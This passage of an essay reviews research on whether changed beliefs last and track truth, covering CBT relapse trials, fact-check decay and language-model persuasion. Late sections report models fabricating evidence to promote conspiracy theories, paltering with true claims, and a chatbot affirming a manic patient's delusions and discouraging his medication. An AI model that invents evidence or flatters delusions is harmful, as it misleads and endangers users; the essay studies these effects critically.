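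The amount of evidence probably matters too. A canvasser who talks for five minutes can make only a few points about immigration, and the voter may have heard them all before. The models made dozens, often on less familiar subjects. So the failure of the canvassers' arguments doesn't show that better-informed ones would also have failed on the doorstep.

The studies also measured their effects at different times. The models' large effects come from ratings people gave immediately after the conversation, whereas Kalla and Broockman's first survey came days later and their last one months later. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If people's answers had a standard deviation of about 25 points, which would be typical for such a scale, 1.9 points is roughly 0.08 standard deviations,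 the same as the effect of the full conversation about immigrants. This comparison is rough because the countries and questions differed, but facts may appear more effective mostly because researchers measured their effects sooner.

Stories and evidence also overlap. If a voter believes that transgender women are dangerous, hearing how one of them was treated in a restaurant gives him some evidence against that belief, although one case proves little about a group. Remembering a time when he was judged for being different also gives him a reason to object to treating other people that way, and he can accept or reject this argument like any other. But a story may also work simply by making him feel sympathy, and the experiments can't separate these effects. To do so, researchers could give people either a story or an equally detailed factual case about the same group, then measure factual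 beliefs, feelings and policy views separately, immediately and months later.

Even then, they would learn little about whether argument can change someone's basic values. The canvassers asked voters about a time when compassion had mattered to them and encouraged them to extend it to immigrants, but didn't try to persuade anyone that compassion matters. Similarly, a supporter of the death penalty who thinks that murderers deserve to die might come to oppose it after learning how often courts convict innocent people, because he already thinks that the innocent don't deserve to die. He would have changed his mind about the policy but still think that murderers deserve to die.

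## How long do changed beliefs last?

The effects of political conversations with language models mostly faded within months, but people who had discussed a conspiracy theory with a model still doubted it two months later. A rating someone gives today is therefore a poor guide to what they will believe next year.

A change in belief can fade because the person forgets the counter-argument. Six months after her thought record, Ruth may remember that her director made eleven comments but not that nine of them were about wording and layout. Or she may remember this but stop believing it when she is exhausted or low, because stress brings the old belief back. She may also encounter new evidence for the old belief. If a new director sighs whenever she asks a question, that is some evidence that she is incompetent, and it may be reasonable for her to take it seriously. A written note of the counter-argument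 might help if she forgets it, but it wouldn't do much to address the new evidence.

### Relapse after therapy ends

Researchers have mostly studied how long CBT's effects last by counting relapses, in which patients who had improved become depressed again. *Prevention of Relapse Following Cognitive Therapy vs Medications* (Hollon, DeRubeis and colleagues, 2005) followed 104 patients who had improved after 16 weeks of treatment for moderate to severe depression. Those who had received cognitive therapy stopped treatment, apart from up to three optional booster sessions over the next year. The researchers randomly assigned those who had taken medication either to continue it or to be switched to a placebo without their knowledge.

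| During the following year | Patients | Relapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive therapy had ended | 35 | 31% |
| Medication continued | 34 | 47% |
| A placebo replaced the medication | 35 | 76% |

Patients who had finished therapy clearly did better than those who had come off medication, but their advantage over patients who stayed on medication could have been due to chance. In the second year, when all treatment had stopped, 5 of 20 former therapy patients became depressed again, compared with 7 of 14 who had just come off medication. These figures exclude patients who didn't improve initially. Of the 60 patients who began cognitive therapy, only 15 improved and then stayed well for both years.

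*Does cognitive behaviour therapy have an enduring effect* (Cuijpers, Hollon and colleagues, 2013) combined nine studies with 506 patients and found much the same pattern. The odds of relapse were 2.6 times as high after stopping medication as after finishing CBT. For patients who stayed on medication, the odds were 1.6 times as high as after CBT, but the plausible range (0.97 to 2.72) includes 1, which would mean no difference.

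Newer reviews are less consistent. Voderholzer, Barton and colleagues (2024), in *Enduring effects of psychotherapy, antidepressants and their combination for depression*, covered only trials with at least a year of follow-up after treatment. Patients who had received psychotherapy of various kinds were 42% less likely to relapse than those who had taken medication, although only two of the nine trials found a reliable advantage on their own. *Psychological interventions for the prevention of depression relapse*, a network meta-analysis of 25 trials, instead found that CBT prevented relapse less well than medication at every follow-up from 9 to 24 months. Network estimates can draw on trials that never compared the two treatments directly, so this result makes the other findings less secure but doesn't overturn them.

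Comparing therapy with medication is also a problematic way to measure whether therapy's effects last. Hollon himself asks, in *Is Cognitive Therapy Enduring or Antidepressant Medications Iatrogenic?* (2020), whether therapy protects people or whether antidepressants prolong the underlying depression while suppressing its symptoms. If antidepressants do prolong it, therapy patients could relapse less often than medication patients even if therapy had no lasting effect. The way people come off medication may matter too. Zaccoletti, Mosconi and Gastaldon report in *Comparison of antidepressant deprescribing strategies in individuals with clinically remitted depression* that tapering slowly with psychological support prevents relapse as well as staying on the drug does, and better than stopping quickly.

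Comparisons with usual care partly avoid this difficulty. Bockting, Spinhoven and colleagues (2009), in *Long-Term Effects of Preventive Cognitive Therapy in Recurrent Depression*, followed people for five and a half years after group therapy designed to prevent further episodes. *Cost-effectiveness of nurse-led self-help for recurrent depression in the primary care setting* reports that, among those who had already had at least four episodes, 75% relapsed after the therapy, compared with 95% after usual care. The therapy had a long-term benefit, but most of these people still relapsed.

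### Staying well and staying persuaded

A patient may stay well because she has kept her new beliefs or because she has kept up activities such as swimming. *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* describes the follow-up to the 2006 trial by Dimidjian and colleagues. Over the next year, 55% to 65% of recovered patients stayed well whether they had finished behavioural activation, finished cognitive therapy or continued their medication, compared with 40% of those switched to a placebo. So a recovery can last even if no one has argued with the patient's beliefs.

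Relapse trials often don't show what happened to those beliefs, because researchers stop measuring them too soon. A-Tjak and colleagues, for example, followed patients' symptoms for a year after CBT or acceptance and commitment therapy, but last measured their dysfunctional attitudes when treatment ended. Hollon and colleagues say it is unclear how cognitive therapy protects people. Their impression is that patients at first have to apply its skills deliberately, and that these later become second nature as the underlying beliefs change. This would combine the compensatory-skills and accommodation models, but their trial didn't test it.

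### What comes back with a sad mood

If therapy only deactivates an old belief, a questionnaire completed on a good day may miss it. In *Cognitive Reactivity to Sad Mood Provocation and the Prediction of Depressive Relapse*, Segal, Kennedy and colleagues (2006) therefore induced sadness in 99 patients who had recovered from depression with either CBT or medication. The patients first rated their agreement with rigid rules about self-worth. They then spent ten minutes listening to a gloomy piece by Prokofiev at half speed while trying to recall a sad time in their lives. Afterwards they completed another version of the questionnaire.

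Before the music, CBT patients averaged 128 and medication patients averaged 135, a difference that could have been due to chance. Both groups then became about equally sad. The medication patients' scores rose by about 14 points, while the CBT patients' scores fell by about 3. Sadness seemed to bring back old attitudes in people who had recovered on medication but not, on average, in those who had learned to question them.

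This is some of the best evidence that CBT changes more than what patients say when they feel well, but nobody had tested the patients' reactions to sadness before treatment, so the groups may have differed from the start. CBT patients had also spent months discussing attitudes like those on the questionnaire and may have known which answers their therapists would prefer. Or they may have had the old thoughts and corrected them before answering, as the compensatory-skills model would predict.

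Segal and colleagues then followed the patients for 18 months. Of those whose scores had risen by at least 8 points, 69% relapsed, compared with about 30% of the rest. The researchers chose the 8-point threshold using the same patients' results, so the difference would probably be smaller in a new group. CBT patients did not relapse reliably less often than medication patients (39% against 47.5%), although their attitudes had reacted less to sadness. Most medication patients were still taking their drug when the researchers tested them, and the drug may have protected them in another way.

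Later studies support only part of this. In *Cognitive reactivity, dysfunctional attitudes, and depressive relapse and recurrence*, Jarrett, Minhajuddin and colleagues (2012) tried a similar procedure on 213 people who had improved with cognitive therapy but hadn't fully recovered. Mood fell in 80% of them, but contrary to expectation, dysfunctional attitudes didn't rise, much as in Segal's CBT group. However, the attitudes people reported in their ordinary mood did predict relapse over the next two to three years, so some old beliefs had apparently persisted and could be detected without using sad music to lower mood.

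Solis, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive reactivity compared to other risk factors*, followed 1,734 Dutch adults for up to nine years. They asked people how their thinking changes when they feel low, rather than inducing sadness. People who reported stronger reactions were more likely to become depressed for the first time. Among people with a history of depression, the answers no longer reliably predicted relapse once the researchers adjusted for lingering symptoms, personality and other risks. It is plausible that relapse begins when a low mood revives an old belief, but the evidence is mixed.

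### How quickly fact-checks fade

Researchers who study factual corrections have an easier task because they can ask about the same claim each time. Dartmouth's *Fact Checks on COVID-19 Misperceptions Need Boosters* (2022) describes one of the most discouraging results from this research, found in experiments by John Carey, Brendan Nyhan and others. In 2020 they gave about half of their American and British participants four short articles debunking false claims, for example that antibiotics cure COVID-19 or that China created the virus as a weapon. The rest read about other subjects.

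The articles at first reduced the perceived accuracy of the false claims by about 30% in the United States and 45% in Britain. But at the next survey, roughly one month later in the United States and two months later in Britain, the researchers could no longer detect an effect. By their estimates, any remaining effect was at most about a quarter of its original size in the United States and about a third in Britain.

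Forgetting is one explanation. Carey and colleagues also suggest that the volume of news and misinformation about the pandemic may have overwhelmed the articles' effect. Someone who reads one article about antibiotics in June and then hears the false claim every week has new reasons to believe it, even if they are bad ones.

Corrections about the 2020 American election first seemed to last longer. Alexander Coppock and colleagues ran eight experiments with 17,629 people and reported in 2023 that 66% of a fact-check's effect remained after one week and 50% after more than two weeks. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* explains that both percentages were wrong because they came from an earlier version of the analysis, and that a copying mistake in the code had made the result after more than two weeks look statistically reliable.

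The corrected figure is 49% for one week and 34% for more than two weeks. The plausible range for the second figure runs from below zero to 76%, so the effect may have disappeared altogether. The 34% is an average across the six claims that the researchers followed for this long, and only one of them still showed a reliable effect. That claim concerned Donald Trump's reaction to the separation of migrant children from their parents, and the effect of the correction had barely faded. With only one such case, we can't tell why the effect lasted.

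### Forgetting that a claim was false

A corrected belief can drift back towards its old level, which psychologists call belief regression. The person may remember the claim but forget the correction. This is a particular problem because a correction usually has to repeat the claim, and familiarity alone can make a claim seem truer.

In *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (2023), Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues had 612 people rate 16 false and 16 true statements. Some then learned which statements were true and which were false, while others just rated them again. People who read a correction readily changed their minds at first, but the change rarely lasted. They were more likely to return to a false belief if they had forgotten the correction.

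This supports the idea that forgetting matters, but memory and belief might also go together because people who never found the correction convincing are less likely to remember it. To separate these explanations, researchers could remind a random half of the participants that a claim was corrected, without repeating the evidence. The reminder should restore most of the lost effect if forgetting is the main cause, but much less if people have met new arguments for the claim.

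### Reminders and booster sessions

Kemp (2024) concludes from earlier research that reminding people of a false story can make a correction more or less effective, depending partly on how they have linked the two in memory. If Ruth wrote down only "He can see I'm not up to this job", rereading it might make things worse, but her thought record puts the old thought and her answer to it on the same page.

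Nyhan advises debunking false claims repeatedly, but his experiment gives limited support for this. Some participants read the same COVID-19 articles again in the next survey. The second reading lowered their belief in the false claims again, but by no more than a first reading did for other people. Each reading seemed to work for a while without adding to the effect of the last. The researchers could check whether the effect of two readings lasted longer than that of one only in the United States, and only after seven months, when they found no consistent effect of either. They did not test more than two readings, or the same correction from several sources.

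In therapy, continuing the sessions seems to help. *Cost-effectiveness of nurse-led self-help* cites a 2007 meta-analysis by Vittengl and colleagues, in which further CBT for people who had already improved reduced recurrence over about three years from 73% to 40%. That is much more therapy than the three optional booster sessions in Hollon's trial. Some of Hollon's patients spread theirs out and others saved them for a crisis. The boosters weren't assigned at random, so we can't tell how much they contributed.

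The evidence on anxiety is thinner. *Psychological interventions to prevent relapse in anxiety and depression* found only two trials. In one, 5% of patients who had maintenance CBT relapsed within 21 months, compared with 18% of those who had only assessments. In the other, patients were coming off medication, and about two thirds relapsed with or without CBT.

Sessions spread over several years could counter all three causes of fading. The therapist can remind a client of what she worked out, see her when she is low, and discuss whatever her new director has just said. The trials can't show which of these matters, because they measured relapses rather than beliefs.

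### The follow-ups side by side

The table compares the longest follow-up for each kind of belief covered so far. The percentages are rough, because some studies compared people with a control group and others compared them with their own earlier ratings.

| Belief, and what changed it | Longest follow-up | Share of the first effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Negative beliefs about oneself (CBT) | 5.5 years for relapse, but only around the end of treatment for beliefs | Not measured in these trials |
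| Persecutory delusions (Feeling Safe, compared with befriending) | 6 months after therapy ended | About 80%, but what remained could be chance |
| Conspiracy theories (dialogue with a language model) | 2 months | Nearly all, though only about half after one month for antisemitic theories |
| Views on a minority group (deep canvassing) | 3 months | Unknown, because the first survey came days after the conversation |
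| Views on policy (conversation with a language model) | 5 to 10 months | About 15% |
| False claims about COVID-19 (fact-checks) | 7 months | None that researchers could detect, even after 1 to 2 months |
| False claims in an election (fact-checks) | Just over 2 weeks | About 34%, possibly none |

The effects of dialogues about conspiracy theories lasted much better than those of fact-checks, which is surprising because both mainly supply facts. People in the dialogues stated their own reasons and read replies to them, which may have made the replies easier to remember. They may also have come across less new material on the topic afterwards. Few people hear a new argument about the Kennedy assassination in a typical month, whereas in 2020 it was hard to avoid hearing about COVID-19 or the election. Researchers could test this by giving people either a tailored dialogue or a standard fact-check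 about the same claim, then recording how often they come across that claim over the next few months.

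## Does persuasion of this kind lead people toward the truth?

A change of belief can last for years and still be a mistake. Most of the experiments on conspiracy theories tried to persuade people of something true, so they couldn't show whether the same method would work just as well for a falsehood. If it would, people can't treat the fact that they were persuaded as evidence that they are now right. By Bayes' rule, finding an argument convincing is evidence for its conclusion only if true conclusions are more likely than false ones to come with convincing arguments.

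### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it. The researchers kept only people who gave ratings between 25 and 75, so that belief could move either way. A language model then argued for or against the theory, and in three of the experiments it was allowed to invent evidence. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model that argued for one was nearly always promoting a falsehood.

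The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Belief in the conspiracy theory averaged 55 beforehand. It fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when the model argued for it. The difference in size between these two changes could easily be chance. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, which argued for conspiracies just as readily and was about as persuasive.

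One participant in the second experiment was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after the model supplied fabricated evidence, then fell to 10% after a fresh copy of the model corrected the false claims in another conversation. Few people moved this far, but the corrections generally worked. In the first experiment, they lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. However, people received the corrections within minutes and gave their last rating straight afterwards. Someone misled by a model at home may never get a correction, and the effects of corrections often fade.

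People didn't seem to notice that the model was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments for conspiracies as stronger and more informative than its arguments against them, and no more biased. (An analysis that pooled all four experiments slightly favoured the model that argued against conspiracies, so this preference may not be general.)

One result suggested that truth has an advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points towards the model's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Very large changes of mind were therefore about twice as common when the model argued for the truth. The researchers noticed this only after looking at the results, but they found the same pattern in the fourth experiment.

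Persuasion toward the truth also had more effect on what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against the theory cut the proportion who would post in support of it by 24 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that proportion by at most 9 points, depending on the model, and none of the increases was statistically reliable. People may be more careful about what they tell others than what they privately believe.

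### When the model has to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a theory, but when it argued for one, it raised belief by only 4.6 points, about a third of the earlier effect. In the fourth experiment, the researchers compared four newer models and again allowed them to invent evidence.

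| Model told to argue for the theory | Average change in belief | Share of its claims rated false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | 27% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theory. When GPT-4o had to be accurate, it didn't make the case for the conspiracy in about 15% of conversations, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did make the case, it was still less persuasive than before. But in the fairest comparison, arguments against a theory were only about 3 points more effective than arguments for one, and this difference was barely reliable. The third experiment was also exploratory, because the researchers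 hadn't registered it separately in advance.

These results change how we should understand *Just the Facts*, in which dialogues lost most of their effect when the model couldn't use evidence or reasoning. People do seem to respond to evidence, but invented evidence can work as well as real evidence, because they can't check a dozen claims during a short conversation. It is still reasonable to give some weight to a detailed answer from a source that is usually right, since most of us know about subjects like spaceflight only from what other people have told us. But this means that whether a conversation leads someone towards the truth depends heavily on the other party's honesty. When both sides had to be accurate, the case against the theories was stronger, presumably because there is more good evidence against a false theory than for it.

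Accurate claims can still mislead. Someone arguing that the moon landings were staged could truthfully say that NASA lost its original tapes of the first moonwalk, without mentioning that copies of the broadcast survive. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. In each of their first two experiments, belief still rose by about 11 points in the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports a similar problem in a mathematical model of perfectly rational users. When a chatbot tended to agree with them, requiring it to be factual reduced the risk that they would become confident of outlandish beliefs, but didn't eliminate it.

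### Is the client's belief false?

A therapist could talk a client out of a true belief without trying to mislead them. CBT therapists usually suspect that a very distressing belief is distorted. In The Conversation, the philosopher Sahanika Ratnayake accepts that CBT works but gives three reasons to question this assumption.

The first objection is that mentally healthy people also jump to conclusions and believe false things, so poor reasoning doesn't clearly distinguish people who are ill. This is a fair criticism of some explanations of depression, but it doesn't show that any particular client is reasoning well. If Ruth misreads her director's comments, she is still mistaken, even though other people make similar mistakes.

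Ratnayake's second reason is that the questionnaires researchers use to detect distorted thinking often measure something else. Agreeing with "I'm so disappointed in myself" reports a feeling. To know whether "I do few things as well as others" is true, a person would need to know how well other people do things. The Dysfunctional Attitude Scale, which several CBT trials used, includes the claim that a worthwhile person must help everyone who needs it. Someone who stops agreeing with this has changed her moral standards, but she hasn't necessarily become more accurate about anything. So improved scores during therapy don't show that clients' beliefs are becoming truer.

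The third reason is depressive realism, the idea that depressed people see some things more accurately than other people do. It comes from experiments that the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979. Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* describes how they gave students a button and a light that came on occasionally, then asked how much control the button gave them over the light. Students with symptoms of depression judged their control more accurately, while the others tended to overestimate it.

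Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, tried to reproduce the result with samples of 246 and 134 people and found no evidence for it. In one sample, people with more symptoms of depression overestimated their control, and in the other, symptoms made no difference. Alloy replied that this wasn't a true replication because the researchers had repeated only one of the four original experiments, the one with the weakest results, and had asked people to judge the light throughout the task instead of only at the end. They had also measured depression beforehand, so people's moods might have changed by the day of the experiment.

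These are reasonable objections, but the effect already looked fragile. A 2012 meta-analysis of 75 studies found that it was small and depended on the method. A LessWrong review, *moderately more than you wanted to know depressive realism*, describes an earlier experiment in which depressed students were the overconfident ones when somebody was watching. Jordan News quotes Alloy herself as saying it "simply isn't true" that depressed people perceive the world more accurately in general. Even if they were better at judging how much control a button gave them, this would tell us little about whether they are right to think that nobody could love them.

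Ratnayake's criticism doesn't depend on depressive realism, though. Some clients have bleak beliefs because their situation is bleak. A man with incurable cancer who expects to die within two years may be right, and so may a woman who thinks she can't pay her debts. Moorey warns that such realistic thoughts can lead to rumination and to more speculative thoughts. The man might go on to think that his wife will never be happy again, a prediction he and his therapist can examine without disputing his prognosis. When someone has permanently lost the ability to do something, Moorey suggests asking what they valued about it and looking for another way to get that.

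Ratnayake also thinks it is unjust to tell people they are irrational without good evidence, especially when they have come for help. She calls this epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging someone by failing to take them seriously as a source of knowledge. For example, a client whose employer really is mistreating her may come to distrust an accurate judgement because her therapist keeps suggesting other explanations.

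### Does an open inquiry answer the objection?

The usual reply is that a CBT therapist doesn't assume in advance whether a client's fear is true, so examining the evidence can confirm it. Judith Beck acknowledges that a client who thinks her partner is cheating may be right, and Scott Alexander occasionally concluded that everyone really did hate his patient.

Bamboulis and Bortolotti (2022), in *The epistemic relevance of cognitive behavioural therapy*, develop this reply using one of Ratnayake's examples. A student they call Susie gets a mediocre mark on a test and is certain she will fail the whole course. Her therapist helps her think of other explanations for the mark. The test might have been the hardest on the course or covered material not yet taught, or she might have been tired. Susie is no longer completely sure she will fail.

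Ratnayake would ask how we know that Susie's new prediction is any more accurate. Bamboulis and Bortolotti answer that reasoning well involves more than reaching true beliefs. If Susie had accepted her first gloomy thought and then failed, she would have been right by luck. Now she has considered the evidence and some alternatives, so her prediction has a better basis, whatever happens at the end of the year.

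This is a good defence of considering alternatives, but all the explanations in the example are reasons for hope. A therapist who looked only for explanations like these would make Susie less sure of failing even if she were about to fail. A therapist with an open mind would also ask how students with her mark usually do, whether she understands the material and how much work she has missed. The thought record encourages this with a space for evidence for the upsetting thought, but the one-sided positive data log doesn't.

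Researchers could test whether therapy makes beliefs more accurate by studying predictions that can later be checked. They could ask anxious students to predict their exam results, then randomly assign half of them to examine these predictions with a therapist before the results come out. If the inquiry is as open as CBT's defenders say, therapy should reduce the fear of failing much more among students who go on to pass than among those who go on to fail. If it reduces fear equally in those who pass and those who fail, it may still be a good treatment for anxiety, but it isn't helping students distinguish accurate fears from mistaken ones.

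### Reasons to think it true and reasons to want it

Suppose Ruth notices that the thought "He can see I'm not up to this job" keeps her awake at night. Her lost sleep is a good reason to stop dwelling on the thought, but it isn't evidence that her director thinks well of her. If she lowers her conviction rating because of the lost sleep, she has mistaken a reason to want the belief to be false for a reason to think it is false.

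CBT clients could easily make this mistake, because therapists use both kinds of reason. Moorey notes that Judith Beck's manual includes questions about the evidence for a thought and a question about the effect of believing it. The table shows which kind of reason each step involves.

| Step | What the client asks | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a thought to examine | Which thought upsets me most? | Usefulness |
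| Listing evidence | What supports this thought, and what counts against it? | Truth |
| Finding alternatives | What else could explain what happened? | Truth |
| Testing a prediction | Did what I expected happen? | Truth |
| Weighing costs and benefits | What does believing this do to me? | Usefulness |
| Testing a habit, such as checking one's body | Does it make me worry less? | Truth, but about whether the habit is useful |
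| Imagining a friend in the same situation | Would I judge her this way? | Truth, if I judge my friends fairly |

The last step needs care because people are often too kind to their friends. If Ruth wouldn't call a colleague incompetent over two errors, this might show that she is either too hard on herself or too easy on her colleagues.

The first step, choosing which thoughts to examine, matters most for accuracy. Clients choose thoughts because they hurt, so therapy mostly corrects errors that make people unhappy, and not comforting ones such as being too sure that a marriage will last. A client could therefore judge every recorded thought fairly and still end up with too rosy a picture of his life. For someone who is depressed, this risk is probably minor compared with leaving the gloomy errors uncorrected.

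Bamboulis and Bortolotti argue that usefulness and truth aren't always separate. If Susie is convinced that she will fail, she may stop studying and fail, whereas expecting to pass may lead her to work harder and pass. They also suggest that even unrealistic optimism can help people learn, because it keeps them trying after a setback.

Confidence helps in this way only when the outcome depends on the person's own efforts. Susie's confidence can improve her result. But if a man is confident that changing his diet will stop his cancer from coming back, his confidence may not affect whether it does, and might lead him to miss a check-up. Even Susie doesn't need an illusion, since "I'll probably pass if I work, and probably fail if I don't" may be both accurate and a good reason to study.

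### Persuasion and manipulation

We can't tell whether someone was persuaded rationally just by checking whether the conclusion is true, because an honest friend can pass on a mistake and a liar can convince someone of something that happens to be true. In the first of Costello and colleagues' experiments, even the model arguing against conspiracies made false claims 12% of the time.

A workable test is how the persuader treats the other person. Her claims should be accurate, and she shouldn't choose them to create a false impression. She should be open about what she is trying to do, so the other person can allow for a one-sided case. The other person must be able to answer back, ask for sources, and refuse or leave without being punished.

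The experiments with arguments for conspiracies met some of these conditions. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, a consent form warned them that it might give inaccurate information, and they could end the conversation after their second message. But the models could invent evidence, and participants learned only afterwards that this had probably happened. The original debunking dialogues were much more accurate. However, Boissin and colleagues deceived some people by telling them they were talking to an expert instead of an AI, which was dishonest even though it served to weaken a false belief.

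An honest persuader may lose very little influence by being open about trying to persuade. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the model would try to change their minds made no clear difference to the effect. Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment suggests also checking whether a new belief survives once the person learns how they came to hold it. All participants had a second conversation that corrected any false claims the first model had made. This reversed the effect of arguments for conspiracies, but the effect of arguments against them remained.

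A good CBT therapist meets most of the conditions, since she explains the method, asks permission and invites the client to disagree, but her aims are sometimes less clear. When Judith Beck began questioning Brenda, she already doubted Brenda's belief that nobody cared about her, and a client who depends on her therapist may find it hard to reject the answer that the questions lead to. The therapist could say, "I suspect this isn't true, but I may be wrong, so let's check." It would also be honest to tell a client that a thought may be true but isn't helping her. But if the therapist overstated the evidence for a hopeful explanation to make the client feel better, that would be manipulation, even if her motives were kind.

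A persuader can also fail people by agreeing with them. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) describes a study of 215,712 mental health patients at an American medical centre. Only 28 had psychosis that the researchers linked to using a chatbot. In 64% of these cases the chatbot seemed to have worsened existing symptoms, and it rarely seemed to have started them. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 whom chatbots appeared to have harmed, most often by worsening delusions. Neither study can prove that chatbots were the cause, and both could have missed cases that clinicians didn't record. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on one patient's conversation with ChatGPT. After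 taking several drugs, he came to believe that his brain had been perfected. ChatGPT told him that it was "finally unboxed", played down the possibility that he was manic, and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. Shah and Morrin think the drugs are more likely to have caused his illness than the chatbot, but the chatbot gave him reasons to reject his doctors' explanation. By contrast, the psychologists who befriended patients in the Feeling Safe trial didn't encourage their delusions.
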